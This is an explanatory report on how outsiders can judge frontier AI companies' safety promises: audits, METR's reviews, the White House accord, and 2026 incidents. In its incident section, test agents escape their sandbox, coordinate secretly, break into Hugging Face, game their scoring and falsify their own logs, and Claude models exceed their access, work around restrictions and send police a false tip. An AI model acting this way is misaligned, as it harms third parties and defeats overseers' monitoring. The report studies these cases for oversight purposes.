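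Anthropic handles legal requirements, such as SB 53's duty to publish a framework, in documents separate from the policy, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists objections from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Someone who reads only the better-known policy may therefore be relying on promises that a regulator cannot enforce.

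### What a promise is worth if the company can change it

A promise to delay a dangerous launch matters only when the company would rather go ahead. Suppose an outsider thinks that a company with no such promise would delay 60% of the time. A promise that it could never change would raise this to 100%. But if the company would rewrite the promise in three quarters of the 40% of cases where it wanted to launch, the promise would cause a delay in only 10% of all cases. The outsider should then expect a delay 70% of the time.

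Outsiders judging a safety policy need to know how hard it is for the company to change it. Anthropic's board must approve any change to its policy, and the company has to face critical articles and unhappy staff. However, Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so people who relied on the old one may get no warning.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave careful readers some warning of version 3.0. It said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was going ahead anyway. People who treated the old promise as unconditional had overlooked that clause, though many understandably paid more attention to the main commitment than to its exceptions.

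Zvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that it should still face consequences for breaking them. Both points seem right. Changing a promise openly before it becomes inconvenient is much better than quietly ignoring it during a launch, because the notice lets other people adjust their plans. But those people should also put less weight on the company's remaining promises.

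Other companies have been less open. According to SaferAI, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Neither published clear reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies found the old wording impractical or wanted more freedom.

A company can also show restraint that it never promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model. Mathur reports that the delay was at least six weeks, that no safety incident had prompted it, and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Giving up that much time to competitors might raise the outsider's starting estimate of 60% in the example above, but it does not oblige Anthropic to delay again.

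Anthropic's new public goals can be informative even though they are not binding. One goal, due by January 1, 2027, was to build a system that finds ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this goal in October 2026. Outsiders can check that date against the deadline, but Anthropic itself compared the system with the bounty participants.

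### Counting safety staff

Some researchers look for evidence of what companies do instead of what they promise. For a Bloomberg column that Mint republished in March 2026, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people working on safety. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

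The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in bug bounties, but would have missed anyone whose online profile did not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low. Anthropic argued that safety work was spread across its main teams and that the estimate of 119 people there "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI did not respond.

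None of the companies offered a better number, so their objections are hard to assess. Anthropic has a fair point that job titles are a poor guide to who works on safety, since an engineer who secures a training cluster may reduce risk more than someone with "safety" in their title. The figure is also out of date. Mathur reports that around the end of November, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, almost as many people as Glass.ai had found there in March.

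### Whether the documents show what companies do

All these methods reward disclosure. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little can score worse than one that writes detailed rules and ignores them. SaferAI acknowledges this and adds that its criteria reward the presence of a rule rather than its quality. A company could earn a good score for setting a clear danger threshold even if the threshold were so high that a dangerous model would pass.

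Grades may encourage the empty ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described. A company that wanted a better score could quickly add a risk committee to its framework, and the graders would have no way of knowing whether the committee ever met. Disclosure can also lower a company's grade. OpenAI was the only company to reveal how outside testing related to its own use of a model, and the reviewers then criticised it because the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

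The best argument for grading companies' safety documents is that people can catch a company breaking its own rules only if it has written them down. SaferAI noticed that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (much the same as a system card), although its framework promised to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also included specific danger thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Anyone could see the change by comparing the two versions, without access to the company.

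This defence works only for precise rules. Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that sped up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider could have argued from public evidence that a model had crossed the old threshold, but would struggle to prove that it had crossed the new one.

Even a precise rule helps only if someone finds out when a company breaks it. The public learned about Anthropic's late evaluations because Anthropic chose to report them.

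## Outside auditors and inspectors

Outside auditors examine a company's claims or practices using information the public cannot see, such as test logs, decision records and unreleased models, so they can find mistakes the company has not reported. SaferAI's graders could see that Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models on a schedule, but an auditor could check the dates in the logs to see whether it had kept to that schedule.

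Inside access can also help auditors check whether a test works. For example, an auditor could have rerun one of Anthropic's weak early evaluations with a hundred attempts instead of one to see whether the model crossed a danger threshold.

Few outside evaluators have had that kind of access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, and that they rarely examined how a company makes safety decisions.

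### Checking whether a company follows its rules

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that companies hire an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it would control the risks.

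The reviewer first has to decide what counts as compliance. If a framework promises "thorough testing before release", the reviewer could apply those words as written, which leaves a lot to judgement, or turn them into specific controls and check each one. For example, one control might require two people who did not build the model to approve the test results.

Accounting firms know how to check records and internal controls, but may not recognise a poor test of a model's biological weapons capabilities. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research are better at judging such tests but weaker at checking records and controls. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest using both kinds of organisation in all but the simplest reviews. The table shows their three suggested approaches.

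| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation group | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company plans to govern itself | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A few specific controls | A full set of controls |
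| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to a breach | No delay to any work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give outsiders almost no reason to trust the company. A company could fail the review, change nothing, and truthfully announce that an accounting firm had reviewed its safety framework.

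Homewood and colleagues expect outside reviews to improve compliance, because research in other fields suggests that people work more carefully when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. The results could reassure customers, governments and competitors, as well as the company's own board and its employees on unrelated projects. For example, a product designer who never sees a test log could read a lightly redacted report under a confidentiality agreement.

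The reviews also have drawbacks. They take staff time and money, which small companies may struggle to spare. A reviewer who reaches the wrong verdict could harm a careful company's reputation or make a careless one look safe. Employees may censor themselves if they know an outsider will read their messages. Reviewers could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest recording which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see.

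### How much an audit can detect

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover both compliance and adequacy. Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in its industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behavior by AI systems
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
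- harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

They want auditors to assess the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. A public chatbot may have strong safeguards that the company switches off for internal work. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests run without the safety monitoring used on public versions. An auditor who examined only the public product would have missed this difference.

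Findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, because a company may give the same model a new tool, loosen a filter or change who can use it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want certificates to lapse or lose their standing when the conditions behind them change.

They propose four levels of assurance. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could detect | What they could miss |
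|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents and a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, decision records and staff in several teams | Sloppy work, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas; secret training runs |
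| 3: high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

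At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for how it works. They might confirm that a written release rule exists and that the model passes standard tests, but they couldn't confirm that managers had applied the rule. Auditors first get evidence of that at level 2, where they can compare decision records with what staff tell them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Level 4 is meant to satisfy even someone who assumes the company will cheat, as inspectors of an arms control treaty might.

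Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their experience makes the proposal more practical, but they also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

### Certifying results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* gives an economic reason for outside checks, based on what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Suppose a hospital would pay $100 per user for a model from a careful company and $60 for one from a careless company. If it can't tell them apart and thinks half of companies are careful, it should pay at most $80. A careful company whose testing raises its costs to $85 per user would lose money on every sale. It would have to cut its testing or leave the market, unless a certificate allowed it to charge more.

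Publishing more information may not solve the problem. A company that describes its models' weaknesses in detail helps competitors and people who might sue it, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that publish little. Investors may also be unable to judge the information. In a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

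The paper recommends that independent certifiers examine what happens when people use an AI system, including whether it does any good, as well as the developer's procedures and test scores. This suits a diagnostic tool, because a hospital can count missed tumours before and after introducing it. It works badly for safeguards against biological weapons, because nobody should wait for an attack to find out whether they work. For rare disasters, certifiers would still have to judge the developer's tests and procedures.

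### What reviewers found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a pilot report (2025) among the first level-1 audits.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work or escape their control. According to METR's full review, Anthropic provided an unredacted copy and answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

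METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, meaning actions that go against what the developer intended. METR thought the model might behave better when it recognized a test, which would make the results too reassuring. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed, and suspected there could be more.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed another Anthropic report (2026) on whether the company's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model as evidence that the risk was very low. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, a mistake that readers of the summary alone could not have caught.

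METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Similarly, METR said in the March review that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

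That public record came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The reviews, including METR's agreement that the risk was very low, therefore support Anthropic's conclusion more strongly than they support the procedure used to reach it.

METR published its reviews of both the original and revised versions of each report, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Publishing both lets outsiders see which weaknesses Anthropic corrected only after someone else noticed them.

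METR has also worked with several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has widened its coverage.

Outside review is still not routine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the company's August report.

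### How much access OpenAI gives its assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying assessors can see some of its unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

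Critics think this is much less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible.

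OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi thinks the four organisations are good choices and their work is valuable, but agrees that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. Both points matter for trust, because the assessors could learn far more than any document reviewer, but OpenAI still controls much of what they see and whom they meet.

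Employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. OpenAI fired three employees before it announced the programme. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, an engineer who heard about the dismissals might tell an assessor less, which is the self-censorship that Homewood and colleagues warned about.

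### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord in September, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that receives the findings.

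The accord had no deadlines until the companies met administration officials on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
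| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could meet the December deadline for auditors just by signing a contract, since Stan found no date by which the auditors must finish their work. None of the five deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as calling the January standards "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own.

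The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies are supposed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm to test a single model for three weeks, another could give several teams a year of access, and both would have kept the promise. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

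### Whether audits deserve trust

People in experiments tend to prefer companies with external audits, but they usually aren't told who paid for the audit or what the auditors could see. Real auditors often depend on the company for money, permission or future goodwill.

Outside auditors approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard before both collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues see these cases as warnings about auditors that earn most of their income from a few large clients. Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may want the company to hire it again.

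Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor that charges $1 million for a level-2 audit would need almost $7 million in total annual fees to stay within the 15% limit. Small evaluators could struggle to earn that much, especially with so few frontier developers to audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

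People may doubt evaluators because of their affiliations as well as their fees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about AI. People who think those worries are exaggerated may distrust an alarming audit. A reassuring audit that the company paid for may also meet distrust, from people who share the worries. A wider range of auditors would help with both problems.

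Redactions create another difficulty because readers can't judge the missing material. OpenAI removes confidential information before its assessors publish their findings. Companies have good reasons to hide details that would help a thief or someone trying to make a weapon, but they could also hide an embarrassing result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* partly addresses this problem by stating that, except where it says otherwise, the companies had not removed anything else important to its conclusions.

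Auditors may also have too little time to read what they receive, in which case more access would not help much. According to Mother Jones, METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in involved six days at OpenAI, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that the AI tools used to review the records were "super, super unreliable".

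### Making auditors more independent

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, that lead auditors own no shares in those companies, and that people wait before changing jobs between an auditor and a developer. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to choose the auditor that asks for the least access. If a company refused a request without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavorable conclusion.

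Under these rules, the largest conflict of interest would remain as long as developers choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay for audits at level 3, and they want progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways to pay for audits at lower levels. For instance, developers could pay into a shared fund that assigns an auditor to each of them.

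They also recommend a body to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing, so such a body would probably reduce the problem without ending it. Shapiro's worry about guardians who need guardians applies here too, but an inspector who can compare several auditors' work may notice a weak audit that a customer would miss.

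### What a clean report would justify believing

How much a clean report should reassure people depends partly on how much the auditor checked. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in 10 of them. If an auditor checks 20 decisions at random, there is a 34% chance of finding no breach. If the auditor checks 60, the chance falls to about 3%. If the company chooses which decisions the auditor sees, neither figure applies, because it could leave out all 10.

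A clean level-1 report would justify believing that standard tests found no obvious danger in a particular model. A clean level-2 report could also show that staff followed the rules in the areas the auditor examined and that the company had not cherry-picked its test results. Neither report would rule out deliberate concealment, and neither could show that the model is safe in situations nobody has thought to test or that the next model will be safe.

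Many readers would probably conclude more from an AI audit than it supports. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap": the public often thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues want every AI audit report to state its scope, exclusions, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. A customer could then see, for example, that the auditors had tested one model for three weeks and that nobody had checked how the company uses its more powerful models internally.

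## What happened to trust after safety failures in 2026

A serious failure tests a company's safety procedures and lets researchers compare what people thought before and after it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Over the next three months, Anthropic disclosed a series of unauthorized actions by its own models.

A safety failure, its detection and its disclosure can each affect trust differently. A break-in mainly raises doubts about whether a company can control its models. If the company takes weeks to notice, people also have reason to doubt its monitoring, and should be less reassured when it reports no incidents. Slow or incomplete disclosure raises doubts about the company's integrity, even if the failure did little damage.

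### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a difficult hacking test, and OpenAI intended each to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. They obtained limited private data.

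Several of OpenAI's safety procedures failed at once. The test environment did not contain the agents, although OpenAI had checked it beforehand. OpenAI also had a system that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. An internal team had noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July still did not realise that the agents were communicating. The security team rebuilt the damaged system, OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents were back online by July 8.

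The lost warning is probably the most damaging of these to trust in OpenAI's procedures. A new kind of attack can surprise even a careful company, but some OpenAI staff had seen this problem six weeks earlier.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that unknown AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it found that its own agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly on July 21.

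OpenAI therefore disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, but its first account was incomplete. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises it, OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on its own systems, and the two teams then got in touch. Hugging Face had gone public three days before OpenAI's alert, but a reader of this account could easily conclude that both companies noticed the activity at about the same time. On July 24, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

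The fuller account came on August 26, in a 37-page technical report and a blog post. The two differ slightly on how much blame OpenAI accepts. Forlini quotes the report as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have".

### What METR's investigation found

OpenAI also let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, rather than to steal the answers.

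The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This is a problem for any safety procedure that relies on such records.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information. The investigators say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also say they worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

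The investigation's scope matters more for trust than any of these conditions. It did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. The public has independent evidence of what the agents did, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of why its staff missed it. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing that question. According to The Decoder, about a week after OpenAI's first admission, METR had called for companies to log incidents like this and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

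### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI's admission. The company had reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case the model stopped part of its attack after identifying the account it had entered as unrelated to the test. That was fortunate, but a safety procedure should not depend on the model stopping itself.

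Anthropic's internal review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside review, then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine, and the search found the same four incidents.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a larger group of less serious incidents on real websites, including government sites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Another model reached public records that normally cost money. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

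The incident that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no such description. Anthropic thought the model was probably inventing sample text rather than trying to deceive anyone.

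Claude did not break its instructions when it made the false tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions banned logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. In another test, the same model broke its instructions by submitting forms when it should have stopped before the last step. A monitor that checked only for broken rules might have caught the second problem but would have missed the false tip.

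The table compares how long the companies took to detect and disclose three of these failures.

| | Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Fourth hacking incident (Anthropic) | False tip to police (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | From July 11 | January | July 18 |
| Company found out | July 20 | August | September 28 |
| Time to detect | 9 days | About 7 months | 72 days |
| Company told those affected | By July 21 | By September | October 7 |
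| Company told the public | July 21 | September | October 9 |

Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to discover what had happened, and police heard about it nine days later. Most of the delay was therefore a monitoring failure, which reflects on Anthropic's ability. The last nine days reflect more on its integrity, and people may disagree about whether that was a reasonable time to check the facts.

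Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the false tip, which the police website marked as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. If it had reached investigators, they could have followed it for more than two months before anyone warned them.

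A company that searches harder for incidents will usually find more to disclose. Anthropic's count of serious incidents rose from three to four because it searched again. A company that never searched its transcripts could truthfully say it knew of none, so people who trust whichever company reports the fewest incidents will reward poor monitoring.

### Opinion polls before and after

In polls that asked the same question more than once, public opinion of AI changed little after these events. The Straits Times reports that 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Both figures are estimates, so the change between them is more uncertain than either one. If each poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the margin for the change would be about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

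The August poll is also a poor baseline for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had already admitted responsibility in July. At best, the comparison reflects events between the two polls, which include OpenAI's technical report but also Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and several executives' calls for slower development. In the September poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed news about those calls.

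Quinnipiac asked Americans before and after the summer whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The table shows their answers.

| Poll | More harm than good | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | |
| March 2026 | 55% | None of the 2026 incidents was public |
| September 2026 | 53% | OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their hacking incidents |

The first figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) and the second from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac described the September result as little changed from March, and all of the increase came before the incidents.

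The incidents may still have affected opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm rose by about one point a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 61% by September. The actual share was 8 points lower, more likely because the rise had slowed for other reasons than because the break-in and the summer's other events had improved opinion. Nobody can calculate the break-in's effect from these three figures without knowing what people would have said if it had never happened.

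Both of these repeated questions are about AI in general, not trust in companies. Another series, from Gallup (2026), does cover trust, and it found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the latest figure as 27%. But the story appeared eight days after OpenAI's admission, and such surveys usually take weeks to run and analyse, so most people had probably answered before the news. The question also covers every business that uses AI, not only the companies that build it.

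Trust was already falling before the incidents. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies fell 3 points worldwide going into 2026, as measured by the communications firm Edelman. According to *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026), Dario Amodei has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He has an obvious interest in blaming something older than his own company's failures, but the polls fit his account fairly well. Distrust was also so widespread that it had little room to grow. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans gave the lowest possible answer, that they had no trust at all in AI leaders.

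Some technologies have lost public trust gradually and others suddenly. According to IPS Journal, the share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although most scientists still considered it safe. Public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster led Germany to close its nuclear plants. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody physically, so it may be a poor guide to how the public would react to an AI accident that injured people.

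### How researchers could isolate the effect of an incident

Researchers could better estimate the effect of OpenAI's admission by comparing OpenAI with other AI companies. Suppose OpenAI's net trust score fell by 6 points in the week after July 21, while the other companies' scores fell by 2 points on average. The 2-point fall would be an estimate of the industry-wide change, and the remaining 4 points would be the estimated effect of the admission.

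This estimate would be too low if people blamed the whole industry for the break-in, as Knowles and Richards's theory predicts, because OpenAI would then have caused part of the other companies' fall in trust. Anthropic would be a useful comparison for only nine days, until it disclosed incidents of its own.

A pollster already interviewing people in mid-July could compare responses from just before the announcement with those from just after. Few other events would have occurred between the two sets of interviews. But the comparison would measure only people's initial reaction, and they might feel differently after a month or after reading a full report.

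Pollsters would also have to ask about detection and disclosure separately. In March 2026, 76% of Americans said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Pollsters could repeat that question and also ask whether AI companies would notice if their models did something dangerous. Prompt disclosure of a safety failure might improve answers to the first question and worsen answers to the second. A single question about trust would show only the combined effect.

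### How companies try to repair trust

*Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), by the management scholars Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz, divides an organisation's response into four stages. The organisation should immediately acknowledge what happened, express regret, promise an investigation and act on any causes it already knows. It should then diagnose the failure promptly, openly and accurately, looking at the whole organisation. The third stage is reform based on the diagnosis, and the fourth is evaluating whether the reforms worked.

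Gillespie and Dietz argue that after a failure, an organisation must restrict the behaviour that caused the distrust and give people new evidence of its ability, integrity and benevolence. An apology alone does neither well. Gillespie and Dietz wrote mainly about employees' trust, so the theory fits an engineer at OpenAI better than a member of the public, who sees much less of the reforms.

| Stage | OpenAI after the break-in | Anthropic after its incidents |
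|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and admitted responsibility | Told the affected agencies and the White House; turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations |
| Diagnosis | Published its own report and let METR publish another | Searched its transcripts and published its findings |
| Reforms | Paused some training, extended its monitoring and wrote new rules for stopping tests | Began blocking escape attempts automatically and changed how it trains its models |
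| Evaluation | Let outsiders test its monitoring, and they found gaps | Promised to restore internet access only once it has confirmed that its monitoring works |

OpenAI's immediate response included several of the right steps. In its first statement, updated on July 29, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and said that outside advisers and a board committee were involved in the review. Its diagnosis covered the agents in more detail than the staff, and it left open why the May warning had not led to action.

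The reforms address that weakness more directly. OpenAI now has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, but OpenAI says that the people responding make the decision and that fully automatic shutdown is a long-term goal.

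Anthropic began improving its security before the July disclosures, moving about 150 product engineers to security work from April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a system that blocks a suspected escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The false police tip came six weeks earlier, so it is not evidence that this system failed.

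Turning off internet access is an example of restricting the behavior that caused the distrust. It doesn't depend on Claude's judgement or on a monitor detecting a problem in time. But it prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on real websites, which customers will ask them to use, so the company will eventually have to rely on its monitoring again.

### Restraint or repeated failure

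OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence for the hopeful view that safety procedures constrain the company. In August it paused some training of its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI also now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

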